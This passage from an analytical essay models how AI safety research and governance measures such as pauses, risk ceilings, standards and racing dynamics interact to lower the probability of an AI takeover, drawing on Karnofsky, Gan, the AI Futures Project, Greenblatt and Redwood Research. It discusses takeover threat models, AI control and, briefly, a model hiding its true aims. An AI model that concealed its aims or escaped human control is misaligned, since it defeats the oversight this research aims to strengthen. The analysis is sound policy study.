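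Both outcomes are then stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but it requires governments to believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a country that dismissed the risk might rush anyway and wouldn't want an agreement. He is more optimistic about restraint within a single country, where the state already exists to solve this kind of problem.

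### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is less inclined to think in terms of a bar. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he contrasts a plan with a playbook. A plan suits a goal like starting a company, which requires several separate achievements and is sure to fail if nobody acts. A playbook is a set of actions, each of which may be useful by itself. Karnofsky prefers the playbook because he thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

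He discusses four kinds of action:

- alignment research;
- standards for dangerous capabilities, with monitoring of whether companies meet them;
- successful but careful AI companies;
- information security, to make advanced models hard to steal.

He favours actions where some success helps a little and a lot of success helps a lot, even if people badly neglect the other efforts. For example, he expects even a vague, voluntary standard with loopholes to help a little, because companies that ignored it would risk bad publicity and unhappy employees. An alignment method that was cheap and worked on systems far beyond human ability could leave humanity in a very good position even if the other three efforts went badly. He makes similar claims about standards and about a careful company with a lead of several months. He mostly doesn't make this claim about security, for which he can think of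 only a somewhat far-fetched example.

Helping AI companies is the most controversial of the four actions, and Karnofsky calls it the trickiest and the one that could do the most harm. He discloses that his wife is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky's playbook is close to the additive form but doesn't fully commit him to it. If standards help even when alignment research goes badly, their marginal value is positive without much research, which rules out a strict Leontief form. Their marginal value could still be higher with more research. In Karnofsky's own example, one convincing demonstration that a model was hiding its true aims could greatly strengthen the case for standards. Standards could in turn create a large financial reward for anyone who found a good alignment method. But if a very large success in one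 area is enough by itself, further success in the others adds little, and the actions become substitutes.

For small improvements, the playbook and the threshold model hardly differ. With 60 points and a standard deviation of 20, adding one point to technical work raises the chance of success by 0.28 percentage points. Adding one point to each input raises it by 0.60, only slightly more than twice as much. Any smooth production function behaves this way when the changes are small enough. A donor making two small grants can therefore add up their separate effects with little error, but the error would be large for a government planning to double spending on both kinds of work.

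Karnofsky and his critics mainly disagree about the bar for success. He says it is plausible that aligning the first roughly human-level systems will be easy, and also plausible that it will be "fiendishly hard". His view resembles the last row of the table of standard deviations, where humanity may succeed with little effort and the effects of the grants are nearly additive. Many of the critics he has in mind think the chance of avoiding catastrophe is so low that nothing short of a plan could help. Their view is closer to the first row, where the bar is high, its position is known, and the current total is well below it, so piecemeal successes achieve almost nothing.

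The critics' view does not always favour large joint programmes. Suppose the current total were only 20 points, with the bar centred on 100 and a standard deviation of 20. One 20-point grant would raise the chance of success by 0.13 percentage points, while two, one for each kind of work, would raise it by 2.3. Together, the grants would raise the chance by far more than the sum of their separate effects, but almost all of the risk would remain. Someone with these beliefs should fund both only if they expect others to provide most of the remaining points, or if a gain of 2.3 percentage points is worth the cost.

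Karnofsky's case seems stronger on the central point, because nobody has good evidence that the bar is in a narrow range. But his examples don't show that standards could do much without technical progress. He quotes a comment in which the researcher Carl Shulman contrasts AI with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Public opposition cut adoption of those technologies by more than half, and the countries that carried on did not take over the world's production. The effective computing power behind AI, which includes gains from better algorithms, can grow fourfold or more in a year, so a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources could pose the same danger within two years. Shulman concludes that such rules mostly gain time, perhaps three to twelve months in which researchers might learn to align advanced systems or interpret their internal reasoning.

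## What delay is worth without safety research

Shulman expects regulation to delay AI by three to twelve months. That delay is worth little if researchers learn nothing during it, because people would then face the same AI systems a few months later. On this view, governance work gives researchers time to do the technical safety work that protects people.

In September 2026, Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to advance alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models, but he doesn't think this was true in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he considers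 that letter premature because the models of the time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment felt to him like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

So a year's delay might have achieved little in 2023 and might achieve a lot now. The difference depends on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later AI systems. Nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much a government could promise without knowing safety productivity. Its model is the most explicit account so far of how time and safety research combine.

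### State hazard and step hazard

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard rate is the chance per month that this happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

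Gan distinguishes two sources of danger, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger per month of operating a model of a given capability. The longer people use the model, the more chances it has to cause harm. Step hazard is the danger per advance in capability, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

Suppose today's model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and the next advance has a step hazard of 0.05. A developer that takes one month to make the advance faces a total hazard of 0.06. One that takes ten months faces 0.15, because it runs the old model for longer before taking the same step. Slowing down therefore adds danger unless somebody learns something in the extra time. During a complete pause there is no step hazard, but state hazard continues.

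Safety research reduces both kinds. If h is the state hazard, k the step hazard and v the speed at which capability rises, the hazard rate is

(h + kv) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. Gan assumes in the main version that knowledge gained from early models never loses its value, which is a generous assumption about a fast-changing technology.

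### When a month's pause pays

Three quantities decide whether a developer should pause for a month. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead if development continues, w the monthly hazard of standing still, and m the knowledge that a month of research adds. A short pause exposes people to w for each month it lasts and removes a fraction m of everything ahead, so it lowers the risk if

mA > w

With A = 0.5 and w = 0.01, for example, research has to remove more than 2% of the later hazard each month.

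For a pause of d months, Gan adds up the two effects. Hazard during the pause falls as knowledge grows, so total exposure is w(1 − e^(−md))/m. Afterwards the developer resumes its old path with more knowledge, and the hazard ahead falls from A to Ae^(−md). The change in cumulative hazard is therefore

−(mA − w) × (1 − e^(−md))/m

Whether a pause helps or harms doesn't depend on its length. If the first month is worth taking, so is the twentieth, although each month helps less than the one before. If nobody learns anything from research, m is zero and the pause only adds dw to the hazard.

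Gan credits this condition to two earlier works, Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), both of which compare added safety with added exposure. In Gan's version, the developer chooses how much safety research to do during the pause, and the productivity of that research is unknown.

The numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. They concern the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As an example, the group supposes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that a safety-case regime, in which independent assessors estimate each company's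 risk and the government caps it, could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment.

A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and 40% to 0.511. Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates the research productivity needed to produce that fall. The result is m = 0.086, which means that a month of research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. This is a strong reading of the source, because such a regime would also push companies towards safer designs and closer monitoring. If those measures account for part of the improvement, a month of research removes less hazard than Gan calculates.

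The first model in this scenario is fairly safe, with w at only 0.00235 a month, so the first month of a pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Research could be fifty times less productive and the pause would still break even. But near the end of the 18 months, the current model is dangerous to operate and little hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9.

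The table applies the pause formula to other levels of productivity, where 1 is Gan's fitted value. Every row keeps the full-speed risk at 75%, and the results are illustrations, not estimates.

| Safety productivity | Risk after a 12-month pause | Risk after a 24-month pause | Points removed by the first year | Points removed by the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | 76.4% | −0.7 | −0.7 |
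| 0.5 | 57.2% | 41.0% | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 18.1% | 35.0 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 17.1% | 3.5% | 57.9 | 13.6 |

The first year of delay is worth more when research is more productive, so time and productivity are complements. The same is true of the second year only up to the fitted productivity. Doubling productivity again from that level makes the second year less valuable, because the first has already removed most of the risk, so time and productivity become substitutes.

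Halving productivity and doubling the delay gives almost the same risk (41.0% against 40.0%). The knowledge gained is md, productivity multiplied by time, so it stays the same, and the small difference in risk comes from the extra exposure during the longer wait. Apart from that exposure, time can replace productivity just as one input can replace the other in the plain product Y = TG.

### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

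A government that wants to slow AI development wants to limit the danger without handing the lead to a rival. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting the danger to, for example, 1% existential risk per company per month. The group calls this enormously high, since the US aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve.

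How long a delay can last depends on the lead time. The group puts the US lead over China in raw capability at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

Gan asks whether a government can guarantee a ceiling on monthly hazard and a 12-month deadline together. In the model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. If s is the share that goes to safety, knowledge grows at the fitted rate multiplied by

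½ + ½√(s/0.05)

Safety research usually gets 5% of computing power, and at that share the multiplier on the rate of learning is 1. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since developers learn something just by studying the models they have released. The other half has diminishing returns, so moving all computing power into safety research multiplies the share by 20 but the rate of learning by only 2.74.

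Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To cut the hazard by that factor, safety knowledge S must reach at least ln 57, or 4.05, which halves the hazard almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.

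Development would have taken 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety productivity were below 0.57 times the fitted value (17.2/30), even devoting everything to safety for the full 30 months would produce too little knowledge, so no arrangement of pauses, speed limits or research budgets could keep both promises.

That calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model, so 0.57 is a minimum and may not be enough. Gan also gives a policy that works at 0.69 or above. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so it has quadrupled by then, and development work that would have taken half of it now takes one eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research until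 the final model is ready at month 30.

At a productivity of 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the next 18 months add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is higher than 4.05 because the last advance carries step hazard as well as state hazard. The policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. It costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss comes entirely from the first 30 months, when they get nothing at all, which no company could easily accept. (Services are worth far more in later years because the models are better and there is more computing power to run them.)

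Better evidence would greatly reduce the loss from the policy. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the developer could spend 7.5 months learning instead of 12 and continue to serve customers afterwards, and the loss over five years would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the binding input is the lower limit that evidence can put on productivity. Research that measured safety productivity would therefore be valuable in itself, because a regulator could use it to learn which promises it can keep. Gan leaves open whether any policy can succeed when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

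A ceiling can do harm when safety research is unproductive. Gan simulates a rule under which the developer slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling and uses the spare computing power for safety. When safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value and the full-speed risk is still 75%, the rule takes 52 months longer than full speed and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The monthly risk is lower, but it lasts so many more months that the total risk is higher.

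### When safety research achieves nothing

The AI Futures Project proposes three simpler ways to slow development, none of which requires measuring risk. The first temporarily pauses work on improving the most advanced models and uses all computing power to serve customers. The second sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves little for making AI more capable. The third lets companies use an AI in their research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, has passed since its training ended.

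Gan adjusts each rule to use up a year of lead time, then sets safety productivity to nearly zero. The table shows the change in the chance of catastrophe from its full-speed level of 75%.

| Rule | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | +5.4 |
| Only older models in AI research | +16.8 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, with no delay | 0 |
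| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | +7.7 |

The minimum shares raise the risk because the developer spends longer at every level of capability. It takes the same steps as before and adds state hazard to each. Restricting research to older models is worse because it slows development most towards the end, when models are improving fastest and are most dangerous to operate. (Gan has to set the lag at 21 months, not nine, to use up the year.)

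The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down late is an advantage because time is more valuable when more capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance, and because going too fast is riskier at that stage. This may be right if research is productive, but the last months of development are the worst time to wait if research is unproductive.

The early pause lowers the risk because the developer's computing power grows during it. When development resumes, the developer passes through the later, more dangerous levels of capability faster than it would have without the pause, which reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.201. The earlier formula left this out because it assumed that the developer resumes at its old speed. The year of waiting adds only 0.028 to the hazard, since the first model is fairly safe. A 12-month pause lowers the risk only if it begins before month 12.8.

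Other researchers regard the same burst of speed as a danger. They attribute it to a compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and lets development leap ahead when the pause ends. According to Gan, Bostrom includes this overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that an international agreement might collapse after years and leave a very large stock of unused chips. *AI 2040*, its plan for such an agreement, proposes a way for the parties to destroy one another's computing power.

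The faster catch-up is beneficial in Gan's model because Gan assumes that each step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. Citing a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, Gan notes that the result could reverse if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. That seems quite likely, since hurried developers have less time to test each model before training the next. The reduction of 4.7 points is therefore much weaker support for an early pause than the gains from learning are.

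### Complements without fixed proportions

Gan's results don't fit a strict Leontief form, because time and research each have some effect without more of the other. The effect of delay without any useful research ranges from lowering the risk by about 5 points to raising it by 17. At the fitted productivity, moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the risk by 29 points without changing when any new model arrives.

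Still, delay and safety research are worth much more together. A 12-month pause lowers the risk by 12 points if the developer uses the spare computing power to serve customers, and by 55 points if the developer uses it for safety research. The comparison is imperfect because Gan gives each pause its best starting date (month 10 for the first and month 1.5 for the second), and customers' share also differs between them. But research makes such a large difference that the two are naturally described as complements when both time and knowledge are scarce.

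In all the earlier production functions, more of either input could fail to reduce the risk but could never raise it. Here, more governance work can raise the risk if it produces a delay when current models are already dangerous and researchers have no way to use the time. A funder who assumes that delay can at worst waste money would miss this.

The deadline also brings back something like a bottleneck. A longer pause can make up for less productive research only within the 30-month lead time. If productivity is below 0.57, Gan's two promises can't both be kept, however skilful the regulator is. Restraint of the kind Carlsmith describes can replace missing safety progress only while the restraint lasts. Governance work could still extend the deadline, for example through an agreement with the rival country.

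### Whether to pause early or late

If the time gained by delay is limited, people also have to decide when to use it. Knowledge gained early protects more of the later models. But researchers may learn faster from more advanced models, as Amodei's remark about bacteria suggests, and lessons from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan says that a later pause can be worth more in Bostrom's multi-phase model.

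Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety. If productivity is constant and knowledge keeps its value, starting at once is best and reduces the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting at once is still best if productivity triples as models improve. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless instead, the best starting date is month 2.1, but the gain over starting at once is negligible.

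The two make much difference only in combination. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best date is month 9.2, and the pause reduces the risk to 27% instead of 30%. Waiting for better models lowers the risk by about three percentage points under conditions that favour it, but a very late pause can raise the risk by far more than that. In practice nobody would know exactly when the 18 months had begun, which is another reason to err on the early side.

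A ceiling on monthly hazard can limit the choice of starting dates further, because a later pause can't undo a month in which the hazard was already too high. Under the same favourable conditions, a ceiling of 0.15 a month would leave only starting dates between months 13.5 and 15.8. A 12-month pause that started earlier would not produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and one that started later would begin after the developer had already exceeded the ceiling. Starting at month 9.2 would therefore break the ceiling, even though it gives the lowest total risk.

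The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by about the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start now. One argument for starting early is that a government that plans to wait may never act, either because it changes its mind or because people argue for too long about whether AI has reached the agreed level. An early start would also give officials practice. But slowing only American companies could use up some of the lead they would need later.

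### What the figures depend on

The results so far rely on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety of a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. Reducing the full-speed risk to any of these levels leaves the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, to about 0.01 a month when the risk is 25%, and assumes that a pause still cuts the hazard by the same fraction. The unchanged thresholds are therefore not evidence for or against the original judgments.

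Slower development changes the results moderately. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls to 0.50, and the policy of learning first works at 0.59 or above. Under that policy, customers lose 43% of five-year services instead of 13%, since they now get nothing for four of the five years.

Gan's regulator is also better informed and more powerful than any real one, because it knows the hazard of each model at each moment and developers obey it. The AI Futures Project expects assessors to find hazard difficult to judge and to face pressure from companies, and it warns that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A requirement to use a minimum share of computing power for safety research is easier to check, but only if auditors can tell that research from work that makes AI more capable.

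The group's answer is to make companies publish the results and most of the code from their compulsory safety research. A company that secretly used this share to improve its products would pay the whole cost but have to give its rivals the benefit. Requiring too much openness might lead companies to keep their best models out of these experiments, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

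The policy would still lower the risk if some of the research were mislabelled as safety work. In one of Gan's variants, a fifth of the computing power spent on safety in effect makes AI more capable, and a 12-month pause with safety research lowers the risk by 49 points instead of 55. The result would be worse if most of the supposed safety research were of this kind, because the government would get delay but little knowledge.

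Gan's model represents rivals only as a fixed 12-month deadline, although a real rival might speed up or slow down when it saw the leader pause. The model also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules, but a company that could use only 8% of its chips for development might buy more chips or fewer. The model is most useful for showing which facts matter, and its percentages are much less reliable.

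### How many years would be enough

Amodei's "extra year or two" is short compared with what some other researchers think is necessary. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios, A to E, with progressively less political will and less lead time for safety work. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled transition to very capable AI. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where much depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies. In Plan E, the priority is to increase political will.

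Plan A has more time, more safety research and more willing governments than Plan E, so the 68-point gap between Greenblatt's estimates for the two plans is the joint effect of all three. The gap doesn't measure what governance work alone can achieve. It also doesn't show whether time and research are complements or each account for a fixed part of the gap.

Gan's pause formula offers a rough comparison, since it also starts from a 75% risk. At the fitted productivity, reducing the risk to 7% would take a pause of about 40 months. At half that productivity, it would take about 100 months, more than twice as long, because people are exposed to the first model throughout. Greenblatt's ten years (120 months) are closer to the second figure. The comparison is loose because Plan A spreads the time over a slow transition instead of pausing at the beginning, and the formula leaves out the extra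 safety research that Plan A would pay for.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree in a similar way. In his second essay, Amodei argued that the right choices could make the risks "very small", while calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the work. The US lead over China is far too short for a slowdown that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

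The two agree that time is valuable because of the research done in it, but they disagree about how much research gets done in a year. In the table of pauses, a two-year pause leaves a risk of 18% at the fitted productivity and 41% at half that productivity. Someone who accepts the scenario's starting risk of 75% and still thinks two years would be enough to make the risk very small has to believe that safety research is at least twice as productive as Gan's fitted value, or that developers will do much more of it.

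## How each input changes the other

In Gan's pause model, developers obey the regulator and keep to their plans however much safety research improves. Real developers would react. A company that learned how to make its models safer might release a more powerful one, and legislators who heard the news might drop a bill they had planned to pass. These reactions are separate from the cross effect and can change what a grant achieves even when that effect is zero.

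### Cross effects and reactions

Let C be how far developers push the capabilities of their systems. The fall in the probability of catastrophe is then

Y = f(T, G, C)

and a higher C makes Y smaller. The full effect of a little more technical work is the total derivative

dY/dT = ∂f/∂T + (∂f/∂C)(dC/dT) + (∂f/∂G)(dG/dT)

Here ∂f/∂T is the direct effect of technical work, with governance and developers' behaviour held fixed. In the middle term, dC/dT is how much further developers push capabilities because of the extra technical work, and ∂f/∂C is the harm this does. In the last term, dG/dT is the change in governance work that the technical work causes, and ∂f/∂G is the effect of that change on f.

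The cross effect, ∂²f/∂T∂G, doesn't appear in this formula. It measures how much the direct effect of technical work would change with more governance work, while dG/dT measures how much governance work changes in response to technical work. Suppose the cross effect is zero and a new safety method lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. If the method reassures legislators so much that they abandon a rule that had lowered it by 3 points, the risk still rises by 1 point overall.

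The formula for governance work has the same structure, with the term (∂f/∂T)(dT/dG). Restraint can increase technical work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research. Fierce competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI systems from safety to capabilities research.

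*Notes on risk compensation* works out the developer's reaction for a single AI lab. People outside the lab do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so a higher C is dangerous, but less so when S is large. The lab values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is what it thinks a world without advanced AI is worth. It therefore maximises

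(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The best choice is C = S − k, which makes the chance of survival e^(−(1 − k/S)).

Suppose, as an illustration, that k is 1 and outside researchers double S from 2 to 4. If the lab kept C at 1, the chance of survival would rise from 61% to 78%. But the lab responds by raising C to 3, and the chance falls to 47%. A law capping C at 1 would have made no difference before the research, because the lab had chosen that level anyway. After the research, the cap raises the chance of survival by 31 points, from 47% to 78%. The cap and the research are complements because the cap stops the lab from responding to the extra safety by increasing capabilities.

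More safety work lowers the chance of survival here because k is positive, which means the lab prefers no AI to a catastrophe. If k were zero, the lab's reaction would cancel the direct effect of the safety work, and the chance of survival would stay at 37% whatever researchers did. The result also requires that the lab has been holding back. Aircraft became more dangerous overall when they first became safe enough for people to use, but later improvements made flying much safer because airlines gain little by flying recklessly.

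In the comments on the post, a reader doubted that AI companies were holding back much for safety. The author agreed that they mostly weren't, but thought there was a good chance this would change. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is an example of the restraint that would make risk compensation matter. The author expects compensation to be incomplete in most fields, partly because people take time to react to a safer system.

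### Better techniques and a larger budget

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep misaligned AI systems from doing harm, describes two ways to make a developer safer. The first is better techniques, which provide more safety for each unit of usefulness the developer gives up and so narrow what Christiano calls the efficiency gap. The second is a larger safety budget, which means that the developer gives up more usefulness, for example by adding safeguards or, more drastically, by not releasing a model whose risks it can't control. Improving techniques is technical safety work, and raising the budget is mostly governance work.

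Technical work and governance reinforce each other if the developer chooses efficiently, meaning that it adopts the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness they sacrifice. If e is the risk reduction per unit of usefulness given up, and the budget b is how much usefulness the developer will give up, the total reduction is eb. Suppose a developer gets 2 points of risk reduction for each 1% of usefulness and will give up 3%, for a total of 6 points. Raising e to 3 adds 3 points, and raising b to 5% adds 4. Doing both adds 9 rather than 7, because the developer also uses the better techniques on the extra budget.

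Techniques and budget become substitutes once enough of the risk has been removed, as in the earlier example with √(TG). Here the threshold is about 63% if each unit of eb removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

Redwood Research gives two situations in which developers choose efficiently. In one, the developer shares the funder's beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor it distrusts is only a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about safety, but people with influence over it do care, such as valuable employees who might threaten to resign unless the company makes changes up to a certain cost. These employees can choose which changes to demand and, because they work there, can see whether the company makes them.

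The link weakens when the pressure comes from people with different ideas about safety. A company that wants to calm critical employees will choose whatever does so with the least effort, and a company that needs a favourable report from outside assessors will focus on what the assessors can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to pick safety measures in advance, favour those that outsiders can check, and deal with lobbyists who want to change the measures.

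Suppose a monitoring method provides 3 points of safety per 1% of usefulness but is difficult to explain, so a regulator instead requires a simpler test that provides 1 point per 1%. With a budget of 3%, the company now gets 3 points of safety. Research that made the monitoring method twice as good would add nothing, even with a larger budget, because the whole budget would go to the simpler test.

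Redwood Research thinks cases like this may be more important than the efficient ones. It suggests judging a measure partly by how easily people could get a company to adopt it, which depends on more than its cost to the company. It also favours techniques that work even if the company isn't very sincere about them. Redwood is interested in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, partly because it thinks outsiders can test control more reliably than alignment.

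### Cheaper safety in a race

Even an efficient developer may reduce its safety budget when techniques improve. This is especially likely in a race, where a developer that doesn't use the improvement to move faster may lose to one that does. *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives an example with two developers. Each can take a risky step that triples its payoff from 1 to 3 but has an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A developer's expected payoff is higher if it takes the step, whether its rival holds back (1.5 rather than 1) or takes the step too (0.75 rather than 0.5). Both therefore take it and expect 0.75 each, although each would have received 1 if both had held back.

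The table varies the danger of the step but not the payoffs (the other values are illustrative). Taking the step is worthwhile whenever its chance of causing a disaster is less than two thirds.

| Chance that one developer's step causes a disaster | What the developers do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Both hold back | 0% |
| 50% | Both take the step | 75% |
| 10% | Both take the step | 19% |
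| 1% | Both take the step | 2% |

Research that cuts the danger of the step from 80% to 50% raises the overall risk from zero to 75%, because it makes the step worth taking. After that, the developers can't take any more risk, so each further improvement makes everyone safer. A ban on the step until its danger fell to 1% would avoid the highest-risk cases in the table.

The same pattern appears, less sharply, in a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that the outcome depends on whether companies are at a "performance boundary", beyond which better performance is too expensive. Companies that care little about safety are already at the boundary, so cheaper safety always lowers the risk. More careful companies are below it and may use a small safety improvement to increase performance. A large enough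 improvement takes them to the boundary, and any improvement beyond that lowers the risk.

Modeling Cooperation considers an actual rise in risk highly unlikely. In the model, risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner is determined by a particular formula. The table exaggerates the danger because it includes only two choices for developers.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers choose by degrees. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. Its performance, p, and safety, s, are

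p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B are the productivity of spending on safety and on performance, respectively, α and β are how well each scales, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer with safety level s avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1+s), and one disaster ruins everyone, as under the weakest-link rule. If there is no disaster, a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1 equals its share of total performance.

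If two identical developers lose only the prize in a disaster, and α, β and θ all equal 1, then s(s − 1) = 2A when each responds optimally to the other. When A is 1, s is 2, and there is a 44% chance that neither causes a disaster. Tripling A would raise this chance to 73% if the developers didn't change their spending. Instead, each spends 90% more on performance and 5% less on safety, and the chance rises only to 56%. The change in spending cancels more than half of the direct effect, but technical progress still lowers the risk.

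If a rule held performance at its old level, the chance would be 68%. The developers would still spend less on safety than before, but they couldn't put the savings into performance. The same technical progress would then be worth 24 points instead of 12.

According to *Safety and performance with competing managers*, raising B improves performance but not safety. A developer that spent the savings on more safety would protect its rival as much as itself, while the rival could spend its own savings on winning.

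Jensen and colleagues found that a higher price for computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is when expanding both kinds of spending would make systems less safe. They tested this numerically at many values but did not prove it. In the example above, θ equals α/β, so a tax on computing power would have no effect on safety. If θ were 2, doubling the price would raise safety exactly as much as doubling A.

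They also found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes the world less safe. The rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added risk. People seem to behave similarly in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in the race were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

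A rule that requires more safety work doesn't remove the pressure to go fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model to three competing companies. In that model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from 75% in the race to 53.6%. A rule that set the same share of computing power for capability research at every company, chosen to suit the three jointly, would lower it to 4.1%, mainly by stretching development from 18 months to 69, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow. These percentages are at least as uncertain as the AI Futures Project's scenario, on which they depend.

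Technical progress can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to advance relative to a rising safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the threshold rises faster, the firms can more easily agree, in effect, to pace themselves, because a firm that pauses doesn't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. The lab in *Notes on risk compensation* has no such reason to wait, since all the safety work is finished before it chooses C. Developers may therefore speed up when they receive a new safety method but slow down when they expect a better one soon.

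Such restraint is not guaranteed. Racing and pacing are both stable at intermediate levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, as they are in Carlsmith's example of two countries. If the hazard rises linearly with the distance beyond the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### Rules that change who does the safety work

Governance work can also cause companies to do less technical work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use. The game has five stages:

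- the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the downstream firm or both;
- the two companies agree how to share the revenue;
- the provider builds the model and brings it to some level of safety;
- the downstream firm can raise that level further;
- the product earns revenue, which in the simplest version is proportional to its final safety.

Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose one unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, which the companies share equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

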